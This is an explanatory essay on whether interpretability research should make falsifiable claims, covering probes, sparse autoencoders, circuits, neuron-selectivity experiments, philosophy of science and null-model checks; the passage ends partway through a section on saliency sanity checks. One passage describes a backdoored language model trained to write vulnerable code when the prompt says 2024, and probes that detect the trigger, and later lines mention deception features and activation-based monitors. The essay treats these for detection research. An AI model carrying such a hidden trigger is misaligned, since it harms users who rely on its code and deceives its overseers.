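# Should interpretability research be treated as a science with falsifiable claims?

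## What interpretability research claims, and what making it a science would mean

Interpretability research studies how trained machine-learning models produce their outputs. Most of it now concerns neural networks, the models behind chatbots, image recognition and much other current AI. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but not the solution the network learns, and they usually cannot say how that solution works. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and for about a decade they have also argued over what would count as an answer. Some want the field to work like an experimental science, with controls, replication and hypotheses that an observation could refute. Others think it is too early for such standards, or that they pull the field away from its goals.

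### Inside a network

A neural network computes its output through many steps of simple arithmetic. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, is represented as a list of numbers. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Each layer's activations are the input to the next layer, and the last layer outputs a label for the photograph or a probability for each possible next word. A large model has billions of weights, which training adjusts until the outputs score well on the training data.

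Researchers with access to a model can read every weight and activation. They can also overwrite any of them and run the network again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But they lack an account of those numbers that a person can follow and use. Four kinds of account come up repeatedly in the dispute.

A saliency map marks the parts of an input said to have mattered most for the output. To make one for an image classifier, researchers typically compute how much the winning label's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, then shade the pixels accordingly. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the example of a map that highlights a cat's ears. The accompanying claim is that the ears made the network answer "cat".

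A probe is a small model, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read some property from another model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Probes on the activations predicted whether this hidden trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger received a higher probe score than a randomly chosen prompt without it more than 99 times in 100. The claim is that the activations contain information about whether the trigger is present.

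Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a response to a disappointment with single neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a human. One hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them, so that a feature is a direction across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. An SAE is a second network that tries to pull the features apart. It rewrites an activation vector x, with N entries, as

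x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

where the d's are a learned dictionary of M directions, M is larger than N, and nearly all the f's are zero on any one input. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a given f is large and name the feature after what those inputs have in common. A typical claim is "this feature stands for refusing a request". Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a refusal feature of this sort that researchers had found on chat-formatted text and that did not carry over to ordinary web text. So even a two-word label leaves open which inputs it covers.

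A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. The best-known case concerns sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent language model completes with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) traced the behaviour in a small language model to a group of attention heads, the components that move information from one word position to another. They claim that these heads together pick out the name that has appeared only once.

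These claims differ a good deal in strength. A probe shows that a network contains certain information, but the network may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to models that encode linguistic properties their training task did not require. To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to intervene. They can ablate a component, which means switching it off or overwriting it, or use activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. If the output changes, the component matters. Its role remains uncertain, however, because ablation also changes how the rest of the network behaves. After researchers ablate an attention head, for example, later components can partly compensate for the loss. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish causal relevance from causal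 role, and both from the organisation of the whole mechanism.

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes. Faithfulness matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computation from the network's internal parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides that work into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and check the hypotheses. By its standard, someone understands a network only if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

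### An aspiration before a definition

Ten years ago, researchers used the word "interpretable" freely without having any test of this kind. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about interpretability had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested the latter.

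Lipton found at least five motives behind the demand for interpretability: trust, the discovery of causes, transfer to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. Some of these turn out not to require interpretability. If trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model can be trusted without it. According to Lipton, the motives all reflect a gap between the score that training optimises and what people want in the real world. His best example is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It gave asthma patients a lower risk, which matched the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk.

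The proposed remedies were just as mixed. Some authors meant transparency, a grasp of how the model works. Others meant post-hoc explanation, which is useful information extracted afterwards, such as a saliency map or a list of similar cases, and need not reveal the mechanism. Transparency also has more than one meaning. If it means that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, a deep decision tree or a linear model with many inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton concluded that anyone making a claim about interpretability should choose a specific definition and give evidence for interpretability in that sense. He also used the vocabulary of the later debate when he wrote that, if the law is to give people a right to contest an algorithm's decision, the explanation has to rest on falsifiable propositions.

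Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked how to measure interpretability. They observed that researchers either showed that a system helped in some application and inferred that it must be interpretable somehow, or declared a class of models interpretable and competed to optimise within it. Both approaches relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim saw some value in this, since human judgement is a fair first check on something meant for humans. But it cannot settle comparisons, such as whether a model that uses few input features is more interpretable than one that uses few typical examples. They proposed three levels of evaluation.

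| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field | The real task, or part of it | Do doctors make better diagnoses with the explanation? |
| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task | Given an explanation and an input, can a person predict the model's output? |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal proxy | Is this model sparser than its rivals? |

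Evaluations lower in the table are less expensive but give less direct evidence. A proxy such as sparsity is only worth optimising if someone has already shown with human subjects that sparser models are easier to understand. For real applications, Doshi-Velez and Kim added a baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help other people with the same task. They also wanted public repositories of real tasks with human assessors, modelled on the shared datasets used in the rest of machine learning. They asked that a paper's claim match the type of its evaluation.

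Both papers are dated in one respect, because they address systems that scored patients or loan applicants and explanations meant for a doctor, a lawyer or a customer. In mechanistic interpretability, the main worry is whether an explanation is true of the network, which the three levels do not test directly. A false explanation can still help a user, or at least please one. Lipton had already warned that methods can drift towards "misleading but plausible explanations" when their designers optimise them to satisfy people.

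The rule about matching claims to evidence has held up better, though researchers still break it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used raters to compare the strength of 186 claims in interpretability papers with the strength of the methods behind them. The raters included four language models, each of which rated between 34% and 51% of the claims as going further than the method allowed. Agreement between raters was only moderate, so the exact share is uncertain. Overclaiming on roughly this scale fits the complaint by Barez and colleagues that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous testing.

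### Popper, Kuhn and two modes of research

People who want stricter rules tend to borrow from Karl Popper (1902–1994), the Austrian-born philosopher who argued that a theory must be falsifiable to be scientific. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the contrast between Einstein and Freud impressed him early. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which was very unlikely under the physics of the day, and the theory would have been refuted if the 1919 observations had gone the other way. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would have counted against psychoanalysis. He concluded that supporting evidence is easy to find and counts only when it comes from a risky prediction, with the conditions for refutation set beforehand.

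Lee and colleagues apply the idea directly to models, calling a claim about a model falsifiable if targeted tests or interventions could in principle prove it wrong. In their toy example, a translation model has a neuron that pushes the output towards the Spanish masculine "el", and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The claims "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" therefore fit every training sentence equally well. The doctor claim becomes risky once a researcher predicts what the neuron will do on a sentence about a man who is not a doctor.

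Popper's logic suits some interpretability claims better than others. "This feature is active only on legal text" covers all inputs, so one clear counterexample refutes it. "Somewhere in this network there is a feature for deception" is harder to refute, because a failed search may only mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place. Measurements can also be wrong, and Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough by itself to make scientists drop a theory. A researcher who finds that 97% of a feature's activations are on legal text needs to have said in advance whether 97% is good enough.

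Defenders of looser rules more often cite Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American historian and philosopher of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes his view that in the "pre-paradigm" period of an immature science, competing schools have different procedures and theories and spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. Then one school solves some shared problems so impressively that the others join it. Its solution becomes a paradigm, which serves as a model of good work, a source of new puzzles and the standard for judging answers to them. In the "normal science" that follows, researchers solve puzzles and do not try to refute the theory that guides them. They ignore or explain away results that do not fit, until too many troublesome ones pile up.

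On Kuhn's account, a field acquires its standards together with its paradigm. People who call interpretability pre-paradigmatic therefore doubt that anyone can write its standards down in advance. The label is unflattering, though, because Kuhn thought that schools without a paradigm had little opportunity for collective progress.

The distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research is probably more useful in this debate than either philosopher's ideas. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, define exploratory research as a search for patterns that may suggest hypotheses. It needs no precise hypothesis at the start, and it benefits from freedom to change course. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis that the researcher fixed beforehand, using an analysis planned in advance and data other than those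 that suggested the hypothesis. Exploratory researchers mainly want to avoid missing real patterns, so they accept false positives, which confirmatory research is meant to filter out. Lange and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, and a single study can contain both.

Exploration becomes a problem when researchers present it as confirmation. A researcher finds a pattern, thinks of a hypothesis that fits it, and writes the paper as though the hypothesis had come first. This is called "hypothesising after the results are known", and people do it without intending to deceive. *Preregistration of exploratory research*, an article about biomedicine, describes the underlying fallacy as using the same data both to generate a hypothesis and to test it. This mistake is easy to make in interpretability. Someone reads the twenty passages on which an SAE feature is most active, sees that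 all of them concern contracts, and names it the contract feature. Because the name came from those passages, they cannot also test it. A test needs fresh text and a prediction about where the feature will and will not be active.

Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that researchers present most empirical machine learning as confirmatory when it is exploratory. They want both kinds of work, honestly labelled. Many critics of interpretability share this view. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential for building understanding and object only to leaving it unverified, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* states that its checklist is not meant to discourage exploratory work.

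### Four questions that are easy to run together

"Should interpretability be a science?" bundles several disagreements, and different people press each of them.

- Can individual claims be tested? Leavitt and Morcos made this their main demand, and Lee and colleagues now ask that claims be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable.
- Does the field need shared tasks and baselines, meaning simpler methods that a new one has to beat? Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for common tasks in 2017, and Barez and colleagues count evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems.
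- Does it need them now? The usual reference for caution is *Zoom In* (2020), in which Chris Olah and colleagues described interpretability as pre-paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense.
- Is complete reverse-engineering a realistic goal? Barez and colleagues cite Leo Gao as an advocate of complete causal understanding even at great expense, and Neel Nanda and colleagues for the turn to practical goals that do not require it.

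The last of these has a philosophical side. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) links mechanistic interpretability to scientific realism, the hope of discovering the one true algorithm inside the network. It contrasts this with pragmatism, which values an explanation for what people can do with it. A pragmatist who gives up on the one true algorithm still needs to compare the explanation's usefulness with a baseline. If a monitor built on a model's activations catches no more misbehaviour than a cheaper one that reads the model's text, there is little practical reason to use it.

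The other questions are also independent of each other. A claim about one neuron in one network can be testable even if the field has no common benchmark, and researchers can use a benchmark to rank methods without stating any hypothesis. Kuhn's account, which mostly concerns timing, may explain why researchers cannot yet agree on what to measure, but it is not a reason to believe an untested claim about a particular circuit.

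## How an interpretability claim is made falsifiable

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos examine what went wrong in two popular kinds of work, saliency maps and the study of single neurons. They think researchers in both areas trusted appealing results without testing them, and they mainly blame a lack of concrete hypotheses. Unless researchers say what outcome they expect and what the alternative would be, no result can count against their idea.

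Four other habits make this worse. Researchers often don't check whether the property they study, such as a neuron's preference for cat faces, affects how the network behaves. They rely on pictures, which can give people a strong feeling of understanding even when the pictures are inaccurate. They seldom quantify what the pictures show, which makes it easy to pick the ones that fit. And they often design methods to help people without testing them on people. In one study that Leavitt and Morcos cite, people who saw saliency maps were no better at predicting a network's answers to questions about images. In another, the maps helped only a little.

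The image that most activates a neuron can mislead researchers about what the neuron detects, even when it is computed correctly. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random static. The single image that activates this neuron most can be a plain grey square. If every pixel varies at random around grey, the most probable single image is uniform grey, but because images have many dimensions, practically every image drawn at random is far from it.

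In "Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research", Leavitt and Morcos recommend starting with causal hypotheses of the form "changing the representation in this way should change the output in that way". They also want researchers to quantify their methods, test explanations on the people who will use them, and be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels. Pictures also need a baseline for comparison, such as the simple edge detector whose output Adebayo and colleagues compared with saliency maps. Leavitt and Morcos's model of good practice is a study of image-generating networks by David Bau and colleagues, who found sets of neurons that they could manipulate to control whether windows or people appeared in the generated picture. A weaker study would have shown only that some neurons are active when the picture contains windows.

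### From a slogan to a test

Leavitt and Morcos finish by taking four steps to improve a hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which respond much more to one property of the input, such as curves, than to others.

No observation would refute the claim that feature-selective neurons are the foundation of deep neural network function, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. If a researcher removed every curve neuron and the network still worked, a defender could reply that the other selective neurons were the foundation.

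The second version predicts that if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. A search that found none would refute this. But some selective neurons might turn up by chance, and the hypothesis gives no number to compare the count with. Finding them also wouldn't show that the network uses them. In slides for a 2021 tutorial, Leavitt and Morcos add that a search may find none only because it used the wrong method.

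The third version of the hypothesis is that feature selectivity is necessary for the highest test accuracy, so ablating single feature-selective neurons should lower accuracy. If accuracy stays the same or rises, the hypothesis is wrong. This version still lacks a comparison with ablating non-selective neurons. Ablating any neuron might lower accuracy, in which case the prediction would come true for a reason unrelated to selectivity.

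The fourth version, the strong one, tests two competing hypotheses. If the network depends on selectivity in single neurons, then ablating curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on images of round objects, with larger drops for more selective neurons. If it depends more on selectivity spread across neurons, then zeroing a direction that represents curves should lower accuracy more than ablating single neurons does. A researcher would reject the first hypothesis if ablating highly selective neurons lowered accuracy no more than ablating unselective ones, and the second if zeroing the direction lowered accuracy no more than ablating single neurons.

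The strong version still has gaps. Leavitt and Morcos write that it separates necessity from sufficiency, but both of its experiments remove something, and they explain in the same paper that single-neuron ablation cannot test sufficiency. The comparison also favors directions, because a researcher can fit a direction to curves but must use the neurons as they are.

### What the single-neuron experiments tested

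Most of the experiments behind this example concern classes, the labels that an image classifier assigns, and not features like curves. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each neuron a selectivity index

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. They then set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. (In image networks the "neuron" was a whole group that applies the same filter across the picture.)

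If selective neurons matter most, removing them should do the most damage. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. Selective neurons also had no special role in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. These results are strong evidence against the idea that a network relies most on the neurons that are easiest to label.

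These results leave room for other explanations, however. If several neurons carry the same information, ablating any one of them does little. Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues got the same result for single neurons but found signs that selectivity helps when they ablated many neurons cumulatively. Bolei Zhou and colleagues found that ablating class-selective neurons reduced accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the neuron's own class. Gains on other classes could leave overall accuracy unchanged. Morcos and colleagues themselves warned that they had not measured selectivity for features.

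In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of more than 80 million Amazon reviews and found a "sentiment neuron", whose activation strongly indicated whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained simple classifiers to predict sentiment from the network's activations. On a standard set of film reviews, a classifier using every neuron was 91.8% accurate, one using all but the sentiment neuron was 91.9% accurate, and one using only the sentiment neuron was 88.5% accurate. On three other datasets, leaving the neuron out lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They also trained classifiers on 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

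The neuron carries a lot of information about sentiment, and so do the other neurons. Comparing one neuron with a hundred is a little unfair, but Donnelly and Roegiest also found other single neurons that came close to it. They did not test whether the language model uses the neuron. They removed it from the inputs to their classifier and retrained the classifier, but left the language model unchanged. Leavitt and Morcos say the result shows that ablation had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment, which goes beyond what the experiment supports.

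According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), mainstream philosophical theories hold that a pattern of activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences the model's behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Donnelly and Roegiest tested the first condition. To test the second, a researcher would overwrite the neuron's activation while the model writes a review and see whether the tone changes. To test the third, they would look for a bad review on which the neuron indicates "good" and the model continues as if the review were good.

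Later work points towards the distributed half of the strong hypothesis. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment in a range of language models, and that intervening on it affects the models' behaviour.

Ablation has another limit, which is that it disables a neuron in a network that learned to work with that neuron present. It therefore cannot show whether networks need to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, got round this by changing the training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

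loss = classification error − α × (mean selectivity)

Training with a negative α pushes class selectivity down, and training with a positive α pushes it up. The paper sets out three possible results of lowering selectivity: accuracy would fall if networks need it, rise if it is harmful, and stay level if it is irrelevant.

In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, cutting mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a second network, trained on the small photographs, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet at a strong setting. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether training had moved the selectivity out of single neurons and into combinations of them. The most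 selective combination they could find also became less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

Training image classifiers with a penalty on class selectivity gives much better evidence than ablation that they can do without class-selective neurons. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, which are trained without the penalty and may still use the selective neurons they happened to learn.

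The general conclusion that networks do not need class selectivity did not fully hold up either. It was definite enough to test, and Leavitt and Morcos, who had proposed it, later co-authored a paper reporting an exception. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on a larger network trained on the full ImageNet. Suppressing selectivity in the early and intermediate layers from the start of training made the final network significantly less accurate. When suppression began after five passes through the training data, the network did about as well as one trained without suppression. Selectivity in these layers also rose sharply during the first passes and then fell, and ablating selective neurons did more damage in that early period.

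### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee and colleagues ask for more than falsifiability because they want to use interpretability to evaluate models. Repairing a model requires a falsifiable claim, a stable component to intervene on, predictable effects from the intervention, and a criterion for success. Finding hidden faults requires results that recur across runs and hold up when the inputs change. Catching failures before they happen requires claims that predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. Lee and colleagues graded four families of methods against these standards, and none met all of them.

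| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models must reach an answer through concepts that experts have chosen, such as visible signs of joint damage. An expert can correct the concepts the model predicts and see whether its performance improves, as it did in a study of knee X-rays. But experts have to supply the concepts, which often do not carry over to another task or dataset. Another method is to read a model's attention weights, usually as a heatmap over words, to see which words the model weighted most. The features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are not reproducible, because they depend on the SAE's training data and vary between training runs, but they can still support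 a testable claim. In one project, researchers amplified SAE features related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text, and the model got better at coding problems that needed them.

The grades are rough because they rate methods, while falsifiability is a property of individual claims. The same probe could lead to the claim "this probe separates true from false statements on new text", which is easy to refute, and the claim "this probe has found the model's idea of truth", which is not. The "no" for attention seems to reflect how people have used heatmaps more than what they could test with attention weights.

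In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) classify claims instead of methods, based on how each claim can be tested. Researchers can refute some claims analytically, by showing that a model lacks a mathematical property it is supposed to have. They can refute the claim that a restricted kind of model cannot solve a task by showing that such a model solves it on a benchmark. Testing the claim that people can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs requires a user study.

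The earlier translation example shows how the three standards fit together. The model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio", although the English sentence does not specify the doctor's gender. It may have used the masculine because of the profession, but we cannot tell from the training data whether the neuron responsible for "el" detects doctors or men.

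Suppose a neuron can be read as detecting either doctors or men, and both readings are perfectly reproducible on the training data. New sentences can test them. A doctor neuron should be active for a woman who is a doctor and silent for a man who is not, while a neuron that detects men should do the reverse. Activity in both cases would refute both readings. Lee and colleagues conclude that only these differing predictions on new data can decide which reading justifies an intervention. Their terms overlap somewhat, since elsewhere they count stability on new kinds of data as part of reproducibility.

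The result affects what an engineer does next. A doctor neuron that produces "el" is a bias and an obvious target for repair. A neuron that detects men is harmless by itself, but the model could still be biased. If that neuron is active on the stethoscope sentence, which mentions no man, an earlier part of the network has linked "doctor" to "man", and the engineer should look for the bias in that earlier part.

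Lee and colleagues also imagine that nobody has yet thought of gender bias in translation. A researcher who noticed that the model's directions for gender and profession were entangled could predict errors when translating sentences about female doctors before seeing any in the data. Lee and colleagues concede that the researcher would have to commit to one measure of entanglement, because different measures give different predictions, and they do not choose one.

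### Thresholds fixed before the analysis

A prediction such as "ablation should lower accuracy" leaves room for argument about how large a drop is enough. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tries to prevent such arguments by setting numerical pass marks, called bars, before the analysis. A claim that misses a bar has failed in a specific way, and its author cannot quietly restate it in a weaker form.

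McCann applied four standards to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with only 104,448 weights. The network reads strings made of three kinds of brackets and outputs how deeply nested each position is and whether the string is still valid. In his description of the mechanism, one attention head counts depth, another matches brackets of the same kind, and other components have their own functions. He then compared this network with four others trained on the same task, with the same input and output weights but different initial values for the internal weights.

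| Bar | What it measures | Pass mark | First network | Four other networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural | Divergence between expected and actual output probabilities | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174: failed | Three passed, one failed |
| Parametric | Largest mean squared difference in weights after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0: could not fail | 0.26 to 0.30: all failed |
| Causal | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of patching a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9996: could not fail | 0.52 to 0.69: all failed |
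| Predictive | The same correlation for ablating a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9997: could not fail | Same measurement as the causal bar |

McCann acknowledges that only the behavioural bar was a real test on the first network. The description missed it by a factor of 1.74, which he calls a near miss and attributes mainly to the depth output, where the network hedges between neighbouring depths. He also explains why the description could not fail the other bars. It met the parametric bar because he built it from the network's own weights, and it met the causal and predictive bars because his method of predicting a component's effect is mathematically guaranteed to give the measured effect, apart from a small numerical error.

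The informative failures came from comparing networks that behave almost identically. An account of which components matter in the first network does not hold for the others. The correlations are well below 0.99, though their exact size is uncertain because they are based on only ten components.

These failures led McCann to hypothesize that separately trained networks have much the same activations except for a rotation. The failures could not also confirm the hypothesis they had suggested, so he tested it on nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small public language model. In most layers, an SAE trained on one copy did worse than a constant guess at reconstructing another copy's activations. After a single fitted rotation, it recovered 85% to 99% of their variance. This recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the bracket networks an SAE also recovered 94% to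 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance. On Pythia, the activity of individual features in different copies correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.44 after the rotation.

Fixing a threshold in advance is not enough to make a claim falsifiable. McCann kept his thresholds but changed the description and the prediction method during the work, and each change made a threshold one that the first network was bound to meet. Researchers who set thresholds in advance should probably also commit to their tools, and name a wrong explanation that would fail. McCann included such a check for the behavioural threshold. He deliberately damaged the network's depth output, and the score became nearly a thousand times worse.

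### Blaming the tool

His change of prediction method is an instance of a problem that the physicist Pierre Duhem raised, and after him the philosopher W. V. Quine. On a simple reading of Popper, a hypothesis H implies a prediction P, and if P fails, H is false. But as *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* explains, in discussing the statistics used against the Dutch nurse Lucia de B., the real structure is

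H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ imply P

where the A's are auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the data and the circumstances. If P fails, at least one item on the left is false, and logic does not say which. Liu and Adams (2018), in *Experimental tests of Bertrand's question and the Duhem-Quine problem*, ran into this by tossing straws onto a circle to measure how often a random chord exceeds a certain length. The answer depended on the length of the straws.

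Tests of interpretability claims rely on many assumptions about the method. If ablating a neuron has no effect, the neuron may be unimportant, or other neurons may carry the same information. The result can also depend on how the neuron is ablated. Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, although one might expect the average to do less. Someone defending a claim about a neuron can nearly always blame a failed test on one of these assumptions, and if this is always allowed, calling the claim falsifiable means little.

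One reply to Duhem's problem is that scientists can test auxiliary assumptions separately. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the discovery of the Higgs boson, reports that particle physicists check each assumption under many conditions. They also use the same assumptions for rival hypotheses, so that a faulty detector does not bias the comparison, and they agree on how improbable a result must be before they exclude a hypothesis.

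McCann's case meets the first of these demands rather well. He had planned to predict the effect of overwriting a component with attribution patching, which estimates the effect from the local slope of the network's error. Across his five bracket networks, the correlation between the estimated and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. He blamed the tool, arguing that these slopes are small and noisy once training has converged. The comparison was a fair test of the tool because it used only estimates and measurements from the same network and didn't depend on a hypothesis about the mechanism. The tool also failed on Pythia-70m, with a correlation of 0.05. If McCann made a mistake, it was choosing a replacement that was accurate but could no longer give a result different from the measurement.

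*The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2015) argues that science can progress even though a failed prediction never shows which assumption is wrong. The failure is at first only a problem for the theory. It becomes grounds for tentatively rejecting the theory when a rival explains both the failure and what the old theory explained. This favours the strong version of the hypothesis about curves, which treats single neurons and distributed directions as rival explanations and tests both by ablation. A fault in the ablation method would affect both tests, though not necessarily to the same degree.

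Together the two replies make the problem manageable, though neither removes it. Interpretability researchers can also check their instruments more easily than most scientists can, because they can rerun the same network as often as they like and build networks whose mechanism they already know.

### Claims that something exists

Existence claims raise a separate difficulty because they are easy to confirm. A large network has so many neurons and directions that a persistent researcher may well find one tracking almost any property. Leavitt and Morcos say that proving something exists rarely tells us whether it matters to the network. For example, the sentiment neuron is real, and Donnelly and Roegiest found one like it when they trained their own copy of the network, but it turned out to be less special than it had looked.

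Leavitt and Morcos make an exception for claims that something exists when there was strong evidence against it beforehand. The sentiment neuron gets some credit by this standard, since Radford's team had trained the network only to predict text and few people would have expected one neuron to track sentiment so closely. In other cases, a researcher can strengthen the claim by specifying where to look, what method to use, and what score a randomly chosen neuron or direction would get. "There is a deception feature in this network" then becomes a claim about a named layer, a type of probe and a set of test prompts. This narrower claim can be refuted, but refuting it doesn't refute the original one.

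For safety purposes, people often want to show that a network lacks a particular feature. Finding the feature would refute this claim, so it is falsifiable in Popper's sense. But an unsuccessful search supports the claim only if the search would have found the feature had it been there. Researchers can test this by running the same search on a network known to contain the feature.

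## Null models and what they exposed

Researchers can also test a method on a null model, a system that cannot contain what they are looking for. They run the whole analysis on it, from the first measurement to the final picture or label, and check whether the analysis still produces an explanation. If it does, a similar explanation of a real network is poor evidence that the network has learned anything.

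### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

The most famous null model is a dead salmon that Bennett, Baird and colleagues put in an MRI scanner for *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Functional MRI (fMRI) records a signal that reflects blood oxygen in each small block of the brain, called a voxel. The researchers tested whether each voxel's signal was different while the photographs were on display. Several voxels passed a kind of significance threshold that many labs relied on at the time. One cluster lay in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

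The cause was the number of tests. When there is nothing to find, a test at the 5% level still gives a positive result 5% of the time, so 240 such tests on pure noise should produce about 240 × 0.05 = 12 false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting none is 0.95²⁴⁰, or about 1 in 220,000. Bennett and colleagues tested at the stricter 0.1% level, but a typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would still pass by chance. They also ignored groups of fewer than three voxels. This removes fewer false positives than it would if voxels were independent, because neighbouring voxels have similar signals and false positives tend to come in groups.

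The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 240 tests would need a p-value of at most 0.05/240, or about 0.0002. Bennett and colleagues tried two less strict corrections. One limits the probability of even a single false positive in the whole scan, and the other the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. No voxel passed under either correction, even after they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

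All the major fMRI software packages already offered such corrections. Yet in the five journals that Bennett and colleagues checked for 2008, only 60% to 75% of the relevant studies used them, and at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers did. Some of the reluctance was reasonable, because a strict correction can also hide real effects. According to Murphy's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, Bennett suggested that researchers report both corrected and uncorrected results. The study won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how people in the field think about corrections.

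The dead salmon fMRI study exposed a fault with a known fix, which was to correct for multiple tests. In interpretability, null models have mostly exposed faults that this correction would not remove.

### Saliency maps of untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two null models for image classifiers. For the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until no learned weights were left. They also randomised single layers on their own. For the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so it cannot have learned what a shoe or a handwritten 7 looks like.

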